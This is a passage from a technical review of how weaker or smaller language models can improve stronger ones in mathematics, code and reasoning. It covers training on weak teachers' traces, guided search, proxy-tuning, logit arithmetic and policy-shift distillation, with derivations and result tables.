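Yu and colleagues also trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter students only on problems that they already answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. The students improved on other problems about as much as they did after training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. They can't have learned many new answers from problems they could already solve, so this is good evidence for elicitation. It is not quite a weak-to-strong result, however, because Qwen3-4B, though smaller than these students, had been through extensive further training and was probably better at mathematics.

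Very little data may be enough to bring out this ability. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 solutions with wrong answers brought out a base model's reasoning about as well as 50 correct ones. Yu and colleagues found that wrong traces helped most when correct ones were scarce. Adding five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones raised a small student's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, though the larger set also meant more training, which may explain part of the gain.

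### When wrong traces do harm

A wrong final answer does not reliably show how much of a trace is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten traces with wrong answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and judged that six had only minor problems. They also judged four of ten traces with correct answers to be fundamentally flawed.

They then had the same model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and trained a 2-billion-parameter student on them. The student's score on MATH fell from 12% before training to 8%. Training on ordinary wrong traces instead raised it to 19%, and training on correct ones raised it to 23%. The teacher here was stronger than the student, but the result suggests why Yuan and colleagues' smallest teacher did harm. The steps in its traces were probably much worse than those in the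 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's. About two-thirds of the smallest teacher's answers on MATH were wrong, but that alone probably doesn't explain the harm, because the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's traces helped even when all the answers were wrong.

Correct answers also matter more on some tasks than others. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, Chandra and colleagues' student models scored 34% to 38% after training on correct traces and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. The puzzle needs an exact sequence of operations, so a model may learn less from a nearly correct attempt than it would on a word problem.

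Filtering by the final answer can still be a mistake if it removes the hard problems, as Shi and colleagues' strict filter did. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a student trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3%. The filter had disproportionately removed long attempts at difficult problems, but it had also cut the data by more than half, which could explain the result equally well.

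### Does the student learn to reason or to write at length?

Students trained on long traces write more. On AMC, the average response from Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student grew from 883 tokens to 1,546 after training on all the small teacher's traces. Reinforcement learning raised the average to only 1,122 tokens but produced a higher score, so length alone doesn't explain how well a student does.

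The most direct test is *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which damaged a strong teacher's reasoning traces in different ways before training a 32-billion-parameter student on them. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on intact, correct traces. It averaged 63.1% after training on traces with wrong answers, 64.2% on traces with half of all digits replaced by random ones, and 63.0% on traces with every sentence containing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" removed.

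Breaking the order of the argument did far more damage. Shuffling all the steps reduced the student's score to 56.1%, which wiped out the gain. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the student still imitated long reasoning, writing nine times as much as before training and using reasoning phrases 45 times as often, but its score fell to 53.5%. The student could also tolerate only so much false content, since randomising every digit reduced its score to 2.7%.

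*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied the effect of length when a model answers rather than when it trains. It compared longer and shorter solutions that the same model wrote for the same question using the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were no more accurate on MATH (a difference of −0.5 percentage points). Extra text that helped tended to contain checks of the work, while restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

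Together, these experiments suggest that students learn to connect and check steps, and that greater length is largely a by-product. However, the evidence on damaged traces comes from strong teachers. Nobody appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' tests with a teacher weaker than its student. A weaker teacher's traces may have a less coherent structure even before they are damaged.

### Getting more solutions for the same cost

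A weak model has another advantage, which is that its solutions are cheap. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared training data from two models on an equal computing budget. The cost of a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters P, so if solutions are equally long, the number S that each model can write per question follows

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}} \, S_{\text{strong}}$$

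Gemma2-9B can write 30 solutions with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for 10. Every solution with a wrong final answer was discarded. On MATH, the smaller model's remaining data covered 6% more problems than the larger model's and contained more than twice as many distinct solutions with correct final answers per problem. When the comparison was three solutions against one, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems.

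However, the smaller model's data contained more false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Their rate was 7% higher than in the larger model's data on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. In one example, the problem is to find the probability that three dice multiply to 180, which takes a 5 and two 6s, in any of three orders. The generated solution used 1, 3 and 6, which multiply to 18, but counted only three of their six orders, so it still reached the correct probability of 1/72.

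For the weak-to-strong test, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-27B on the smaller model's solutions and compared it with a copy trained on its own solutions. Training on the smaller model's solutions gave better results. On MATH, the gain was 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high budget, and on GSM8K it was 1.2% and 1.5%. These are relative gains, so 5.8% is a little over two points for a model that scores 40%. The extra false positives in the smaller model's data did not make the students' own reasoning less sound, as graded by a model.

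This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that a student learns more from its own solutions than from its teacher's. The quantity of data and the answer key probably explain the difference. When the two Gemma models wrote equal numbers of solutions, the smaller model's data was worse. Without an answer key, more than 65% of each model's solutions were wrong, and the larger model's data was slightly better even when both models used equal compute. Filtering with a language model as the judge cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but the larger model's data was still slightly better. Filtering by agreement between models might work better, but Bansal and colleagues did not try it.

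The weak-to-strong advantage did not appear in programming, where the two sources gave Gemma2-27B similar results at the low budget. No later study appears to have directly replicated the mathematical result. The nearest recent evidence is *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), in which small students learned more from a cheaper model in their own family than from larger, more accurate ones. Its explanation is that that model's text was closer to what the students would write themselves. This can't explain Bansal and colleagues' result, because Gemma2-27B's own solutions should have been the closest match.

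## Can small models guide a larger model's search for an answer?

Small models can steer a large model while it writes an answer, without changing its weights. Training the large model on a small model's solutions is expensive and requires the ability to change those weights. On mathematics, science and code, steering has produced better answers than either the large or the small model gives alone. But the small models in those experiments had learned from correct answers or from a much stronger model, and most of the evidence for true search comes from tasks about people's preferences.

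### How two small models make a score

The guidance comes from two versions of the same small model, one before it was tuned for a task and one after. A candidate answer's score depends on how much the tuning raised or lowered that answer's probability.

Reinforcement learning shows why this works. Training gives the model a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The quantity to maximise is

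$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where π is the model in training and β sets the size of the penalty. The average in the penalty is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models agree and positive otherwise. Now define a model that multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β):

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

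Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for r in the first formula leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible result of training. The log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the untuned model's therefore equals the reward, up to a scale β and a constant shared by all answers to a given prompt.

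Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The untuned small model gives a wrong solution A a probability of 0.9 and a correct solution B a probability of 0.1. Tuning multiplies B's share by e², or about 7.4, and leaves A's unchanged. After dividing by Z, which is about 1.64, the tuned model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. A is still more likely, but its log-ratio is about −0.5, while B's is about 1.5. The difference of 2, multiplied by β, equals the difference in reward, 1. So a small model that usually answers wrongly can still help to pick the better of two solutions.

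The identity is exact only if training reached the optimum. For a model tuned in some other way, the log-ratio is the reward that would make the tuned model optimal, and that reward may not measure correctness.

### Weak-to-strong search

The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the small models can also score an unfinished answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, used this to guide a large model chunk by chunk:

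1. The large model writes K continuations, each L tokens long, for each of the W partial answers it has so far.
2. The two small models compute the log-ratio of each of the W × K extended answers.
3. The search keeps the W answers with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The cycle repeats until all the surviving answers are complete, and the search returns the one with the highest score.

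With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, the large model writes sixteen five-token chunks per round and the search keeps four. This takes about as much compute as writing sixteen full answers, plus the compute for both small models to read the chunks every five tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared it with best-of-16 sampling, in which the large model writes sixteen complete answers and the same small models pick one. Larger values of W × K and shorter chunks steer the large model more strongly, but too much steering can produce answers that score well but are not good.

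GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, guided larger models in tests on summarising Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. A separate reward model generated the preferences GPT-2 learned from and also graded the results. On summarisation, guided search clearly beat best-of-16 and nearly matched fine-tuning the large models directly. Most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2.

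A harder test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a model's response to an instruction is better than its own. Guidance from small models that won only about 10% of these comparisons raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%.

These are all preference tasks. Zhou and colleagues left reasoning and coding to later work, and asked whether the search could help where questions have right answers. It may not, partly because a partial score estimates how well the small model would do from that point. A promising half-finished proof may score badly because the small model could not complete it, even if the large one could. This is less of a problem for a half-written summary, since a small model can usually judge the tone and content so far.

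### Searching a tree instead of a beam

Weak-to-strong search never returns to an answer it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, keeps all the partial answers in a branching tree and can go back to a neglected branch. It repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the prompt, it follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches the edge of the tree.
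2. **Expansion.** It adds new continuations there.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates their value, traditionally by playing on to the end.
4. **Backpropagation.** It uses the result to update the value of every earlier point on the path.

The standard rule for choosing a branch s below a fork p is to take the highest value of

$$Q(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where Q is the estimated value, N counts visits and w sets the weight on exploration. The square root is large for a branch with few visits, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first good path.

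*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the large model to write continuations and the small models' log-ratio to score them. It passes the best score up the tree instead of the average, because the search needs only one good answer, and explores more widely where the large model's next-token prediction is more uncertain. At the end, the small models rank the complete answers.

The experiments covered film reviews, summaries and instruction-following. With GPT-2 as the guide, the method raised Llama3-8B's reward for summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. The instruction-following tests used eight steered models, each graded by two reward models. Tree search scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and weak-to-strong search scored highest in the other four.

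Some of these wins have little practical value. For instruction following, the guide was a tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Tree search raised the untuned Llama3-8B's score on one of the reward models from −0.68 to −0.10, but the small model scored 0.64 by itself, so letting it answer would have been better.

### Adjusting every token

Most of the evidence on mathematics and code comes from a simpler method that does no search. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply the small models' log-ratio directly to the large model's choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, which a function called softmax turns into a probability. Proxy-tuning adds the difference between the two small models' logits:

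$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left[s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\right]$$

This multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, the large model might give "Now" a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" 0.3. If tuning halved the small model's probability for "Now" and doubled it for "Wait", the products are 0.35 and 0.6, and "Wait" has a probability of 0.63 after rescaling.

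The large models were Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, and all the guides had 7 billion parameters. The chat guide was Meta's ready-made chat model, the maths guide had trained on 7,500 correct GSM8K solutions, and the code guide had trained on large amounts of extra code. CodexEval asks for short Python functions, and DS-1000 contains programming questions from Stack Overflow. GSM8K scores are accuracy, and the code scores are pass@10, all in per cent:

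| Test, guide and size of large model | Guide alone | Large model alone | Large model, guided | Large model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chat guide, 13B | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K, chat guide, 70B | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, maths guide, 13B | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, maths guide, 70B | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval, code guide, 13B | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
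| CodexEval, code guide, 70B | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, code guide, 13B | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000, code guide, 70B | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The guided model beat its guide every time on mathematics. With the maths guide, the 70-billion-parameter model recovered 76% of the gap when measured from its own starting score, but 49% when measured from the guide's score. Its starting score was unusually low because the untuned model had no examples to follow. In a study by Yang and colleagues, the untuned model scored 56.5% with four examples in its prompt, slightly more than the 53.9% it scored here with guidance. The two studies used different prompts, however.

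Part of the gain comes from format. More than 99.7% of the guided answers used an unusual answer marker from the maths guide's training data, which the large model had never been tuned to write. But guidance also seems to have influenced the reasoning. The chat guide changed probabilities more than twice as much on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, as on the right, where it writes the result.

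On code, the guided model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter guide in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised.

They also used a small model to supply facts that the large one lacked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on news articles found by searching for each test question, then used it to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the tuned small model scored only 37.2% on its own. This goes beyond elicitation, since some of the news was more recent than GPT-3.5's training data.

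### Passing on the habit of long reasoning

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to make the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B reason at length. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide had learned from long reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, so the guidance came indirectly from a strong teacher. The table shows average scores over eight attempts per problem, in per cent. The last column gives the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

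| Benchmark | Guide alone | Large model alone | Large model, guided | Large model, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

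The clearest weak-to-strong gains are on science and code, where the guide improved the large model by five to six points despite being much weaker. On AIME 2025, guidance more than doubled the large model's score, but the guided model got only about one more attempt in 240 right than the guide did.

The code result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the two guides differed in what they could transfer. Their code specialist had more programming knowledge than the large model, and much of that knowledge may not be transferable through small adjustments to another model's tokens. A habit of checking and reconsidering probably transfers more easily.

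In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used guides trained by reinforcement learning with verified answers, so the adjustment at each token is the change this training made to the guide's policy. A comparison of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained in this way suggests why a small adjustment can be enough. When the untuned model was given the trained model's solutions, its most likely next token matched the one in the solution more than 95% of the time, and many of the mismatches were at words that begin a check or a new approach.

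With a 14-billion-parameter guide, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model's average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 56.2%. Direct reinforcement learning raised it to 58.8%, so guidance achieved about 81% of that gain. But the guide alone averaged 53.5%, and guidance closed 51% of the gap between that score and 58.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, the large model averaged 53.7%, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter guide alone.

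The method also improved a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on three code benchmarks. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, its score rose from 69.6% to 76.5%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the 7-billion-parameter guide's scores on code, so it is unclear whether the larger model beat its guide. The policy shift could also be used to train the large model, but they did not do this.

### Outlines from a weak model

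A weak model can also search in advance. In *Beyond Examples* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), Llama2-7B ran Monte Carlo tree search on a few hundred practice questions. At each step it chose among five kinds of action, such as analysing the problem, splitting it into parts or reviewing the work. The search rewarded paths whose answers agreed with those of repeated attempts, so it needed no answer key. The best path for each question became an outline, for instance "analyse the problem, take one step, then reason to the end".

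For a new question, the method picks the five outlines whose practice questions were closest to it in complexity, and the strong model follows them. A separately trained checker then scores the solutions, and a vote among the best three decides the answer. With Llama2-7B's outlines, GPT-4o's score on MATH rose from 77.2% to 79.6%. Its scores on GSM8K and two other benchmarks rose by less than a point.

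Wu and colleagues label the baseline as plain step-by-step reasoning, but its scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for a majority vote over four GPT-4o answers, which makes it a fairer comparison than plain step-by-step reasoning would be. The baseline still lacked the trained checker used in their method. When they removed the checker in a test with Llama3-8B, keeping only the vote, the MATH score fell by 4.0 points, more than the 2.4 points GPT-4o gained. The same method without Llama2-7B's outlines brought GPT-4o to 84.8%. The weak model's outlines may therefore have contributed very little.

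### When the models split words differently

Adding logits requires the models to share a vocabulary, so that each number refers to the same token. Search doesn't require this, because the small models can split the large model's text into their own tokens. It therefore also works on models that return only text, although Zhou and colleagues used 100-token chunks for GPT-3.5 because its interface had to reprocess the whole text at every step.

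Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the one with the closest spelling in the other model's vocabulary. Their Qwen guide improved three models from other families on MATH, in one case by 25.9 points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead combines predictions for each byte of text, a unit that all models share. Llama 3.1 proxy-tuned with this method outperformed both the untuned model and the small guide.

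### Where the guidance misleads

The log-ratio between the small model's two versions is informative only where the small model can follow the reasoning. Elsewhere it may be little more than noise, and a search that picks the highest of sixteen noisy scores will tend to choose candidates whose scores are too high by chance.

Adding logits can also fail by pushing the large model to keep reasoning after it has stopped making progress. In one geometry problem, Zhang and colleagues' guided model set up the equations correctly but missed the insight needed to finish. It repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. In a problem about a game with counters, the model correctly worked out that 21 counters was a winning position, then listed it as losing. Because of this error, it missed the repeating pattern that would have solved the problem and went back to checking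 positions one at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest weakening the guidance when the text starts to repeat, but did not test this.

Better guides help the large model more. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the large model's score on AIME 2024 from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues also trained the small guide on 10,000 pairs of solutions, one from the guide and one from the large model, with only one of the two correct. This training, which needed an answer key, raised three of the four mathematics scores by up to 3.2 points but lowered the code score by 1.7 points.

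### Would more attempts by the large model do as well?

Guidance uses extra computation, which the large model could have used for more attempts of its own. On AIME 2025, however, four guided attempts were more likely to include a correct answer than sixteen unguided ones. This makes it unlikely that the guide merely helped the large model choose among answers it already produced often. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the large model write more, either by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop or by putting a long worked example in its prompt. Both methods generally gave lower accuracy than guidance.

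Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt is correct, so a majority vote is a more realistic test. Ouyang and colleagues found that guidance kept much of its advantage when each model's answer was chosen by majority vote over the same number of attempts, although on AIME and AMC the guided model still scored well below the one trained directly.

However, guided answers take more computation than the same number of unguided ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide cut the large model's speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, and the guided answers were also much longer. Running two 14-billion-parameter models beside the 32-billion-parameter one nearly doubles the computation per token, so the large model alone could write almost two answers of the same length for every guided one.

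## Can the effect of reinforcement learning on a small model be passed to a larger one?

The change that reinforcement learning makes to a small model can improve a larger one, even if the larger model was already more accurate. The clearest evidence comes from competition mathematics. In most of the other experiments, the "weak" teacher was smaller than its student but started with higher scores.

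Proxy-tuning already steers a larger model using the change that training makes to a small one, but the small models have to run beside the larger model for every answer. Training the change into the larger model's weights means they don't have to run when it answers. This could also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because a small model uses far less of it to write practice solutions.

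### Why a strong student should not copy a weak teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

where π is the student, π_T is the teacher, and s_t is the problem plus everything the student has written before token t. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers normally choose a teacher at least as capable as the student, so a perfect copy is a good result. With a weaker teacher, it is a step backwards.

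*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a larger model got worse when trained to match a smaller one that had been improved by reinforcement learning. The smaller model, JustRL-1.5B, came from other researchers, who had used reinforcement learning to raise the accuracy of R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. The larger model, R1-Distill-7B, scored 56.7% before it was trained to match JustRL-1.5B and about 50% afterwards.

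This happened even when the student wrote the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that on-policy training is not always the better choice, even with a stronger teacher.

The policy shift separates what reinforcement learning changed from what the small model already did. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the small model gave "Wait" a probability of 0.1 and "Therefore" 0.5 before reinforcement learning, and 0.2 and 0.4 afterwards. A student that gives "Wait" 0.3 would learn to write it less often by imitating the trained small model, which gives it only 0.2. But reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability for "Wait", which suggests that the student should write it more often. The shift for "Wait" is log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69, and the shift for "Therefore" is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22.

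### Direct on-policy distillation

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses the policy shift as the student's reward. The student maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y|x)}\right] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where π_before and π_after are the small model before and after reinforcement learning, π_start is a frozen copy of the student, and α sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible student multiplies its starting probability for each answer by (π_after/π_before) to the power 1/α, then rescales. With α = 1, this is the proxy-tuning adjustment applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

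In practice, training works token by token:

1. The student writes up to 2,048 tokens of a solution.
2. At each position, the two small models score the student's 16 most likely next tokens.
3. Training makes tokens with a positive shift more likely and tokens with a negative shift less likely, while the penalty holds the student near its starting point.

None of these steps needs an answer key. Correct answers influenced the student only through the rewards in the small model's earlier training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

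| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teacher (1.5B), reinforcement learning* | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B both started above the teacher and still improved, which is weak-to-strong generalisation in the strict sense. Qwen3-1.7B started slightly below the teacher. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.4 points is about two problems. All six comparisons show a gain, but Feng and colleagues also used AIME scores to compare training settings, so the gains may be a little overstated.

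The two Qwen students don't seem to have improved by copying the teacher, since their most likely tokens continued to overlap relatively little with the teacher's. Training also didn't simply make their already likely tokens more likely, because the spread of their predictions did not collapse.

A student can also be trained with shifts from different teachers in turn. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with JustRL's shift and then with QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B's, and conclude that a student can accumulate the gains. But the second teacher scored 72.5% on AIME 2024, far above the student, so this is not evidence that several weak teachers can keep improving a stronger model.

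### Does the transfer save computation?

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with an earlier project that used 32 GPUs for at least a week to reach a similar score by direct reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

They also ran a fairer test in which they trained the teacher themselves. Training R1-Distill-1.5B for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours, and training R1-Distill-7B took about 320. Training the small model and transferring its shift therefore took about half as long as training the large one. From 600 steps of small-model training onwards, the students that received the shift also scored higher on AIME 2025 than the large model trained directly for a comparable time. At 300 steps, the shift was still weaker.

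In another pair, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.5% using the shift from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, matching its score from direct reinforcement learning. These results support the saving, but they don't show which method would score higher if training continued until neither improved.

### When the shift becomes unreliable

As in guided search, the shift is informative only where the small models assign the text a reasonable probability. Late in a long solution by a stronger student, both may assign it a very low probability, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large without being informative. Training on longer solutions can therefore hurt performance. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had moved further in the direction of the shift with 6,000-token solutions than with 2,000-token ones, but its average score on the two AIMEs was lower (45.6%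 versus 48.8%).

The penalty matters for the same reason. If it is too weak, the student drifts into text where the shift is mostly noise, and if it is too strong, the student hardly changes. The best value differed between teacher–student pairs, and a higher reward did not reliably mean a higher score. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, raising it by 1% when the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% when negative.

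The derivation that equates the log-ratio with a reward assumes a KL penalty in the teacher's training, but Feng and colleagues set that penalty to zero for the teachers they trained. The log-ratio still shows what training changed, but it is not strictly the reward.

### Distilling a proxy teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use two small models to proxy-tune a frozen copy of the student. They then train the student to match the proxy-tuned copy on solutions the student itself generates.

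With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-8B rose from 17.0% to 51.8% on four mathematics competition sets, while ordinary imitation raised it to 46.5%. The teacher scored 48.8%, so most of the student's gain came from catching up with the teacher. On code, the student rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, just below the teacher's 61.5%.

A second experiment used no reinforcement learning. Its two small models were the ready-made 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which scored 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics. The difference between them raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score from 17.0% to 23.0%, so a student can gain from two models weaker than itself. On code, the gain was only 1.2 points.

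### Enlarging part of the student's own update

On-Policy Reverse Distillation, the method of Park and colleagues, keeps verified rewards in the student's training. The student writes eight solutions to each problem, a program grades them, and ordinary reinforcement learning favours those with above-average grades. For each token in a solution, this gives a gradient **g**, a list of numbers that describes how to change the score of every possible next token.

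The teacher's policy shift is another such list. Scaled to length 1, it gives a direction **d**. The method changes the update to

$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{g} + \lambda\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{d}$$

where (**d**·**g**)**d** is the projection of **g** onto **d**, the part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction. With λ = 0.5, that part grows by half and the rest stays as it was.

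As a two-dimensional example, let **d** = (0.6, 0.8) and **g** = (2, 1). Then **d**·**g** = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Enlarging the projection by half gives (1.8, 2.4), and adding the remainder gives an update of (2.6, 1.8). If the rewards had pointed the opposite way, with **g** = (−2, −1), the update would have been (−2.6, −1.8), so the method also strengthens moves against the teacher when the rewards support them.

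In one AIME solution, the student was about to write the total directly, while the teacher's shift favoured working through an intermediate sum, 252 + 504, first. Both routes give 2016. When a correct solution takes the direct route, the method strengthens the student's choice against the teacher's.

The method multiplies the part of **g** along **d** by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new update is zero only where **g** is already zero. The method therefore adds no stationary points, which are points where the gradient is zero and training has nothing left to change. Adding an imitation loss to the rewards can create new ones, because the gradients of the two objectives can cancel at a point that is best for neither.

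The proof applies to the token scores of a fixed solution, but in a real network the same weights affect many tokens, so enlarging some updates can change which updates cancel out. Training the full model may therefore converge to a different result.

### Results in mathematics, logic, code and visual tasks

Park and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students for mathematics and logic puzzles. For code, the sizes were 8 and 14 billion, and for visual tasks, in which the model uses drawing tools to answer questions about images, they were 3 and 7 billion. The scores of the trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final result:

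| Task | Teacher | Student before | Rewards only | Imitation only | Rewards and imitation | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Code | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tools | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

Reverse distillation did best of the training methods on all four. Its average on visual tasks was just below the teacher's score, but the final student reached 70.0%. A single student taught by four logic teachers, each trained on a different task, averaged 58.8% and beat each teacher on the task that teacher was trained on. Reinforcement learning on the same mixture of tasks gave 47.7%.

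For each student, Park and colleagues deliberately chose a teacher that was better than the untrained student but worse than the student would become through reinforcement learning. The results show that such a teacher need not limit its student. Unlike the Direct-OPD experiments, theirs didn't test whether the method helps a student that starts out better than its teacher.

The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, even though the student benefits from that training. The code teacher, for example, had been through 435 updates, while its student had 150. For a developer who already has the small model, the method takes only about 12% more time than ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who must train the teacher first would need to compare total computation.

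Part of the mathematical gain may come from behaviour the student already had. Qwen3-8B has a long-reasoning mode, which the experiments switched off, and Park and colleagues warn that training the model to write longer answers may bring some of that behaviour back. When they repeated the mathematics test with base models, where this is less of a problem, reverse distillation averaged 24.3%, compared with 20.9% for rewards alone, so its advantage shrank from 12.5 points to 3.5. Yu and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B with the mode switched off, so their mathematical gains may have a similar explanation.

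### What the teacher's direction contributes

With λ at zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues found that every larger value they tried improved the final score on a logic task, though raising λ above 0.5 made little further difference. A teacher with only 29% accuracy on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars still helped its student reach about 88%, well above what students reached with rewards alone. Better-trained teachers generally made the student learn faster.

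Following the policy shift also worked much better than imitating the teacher when the teacher was weak. With a stronger teacher, the two performed almost equally well.

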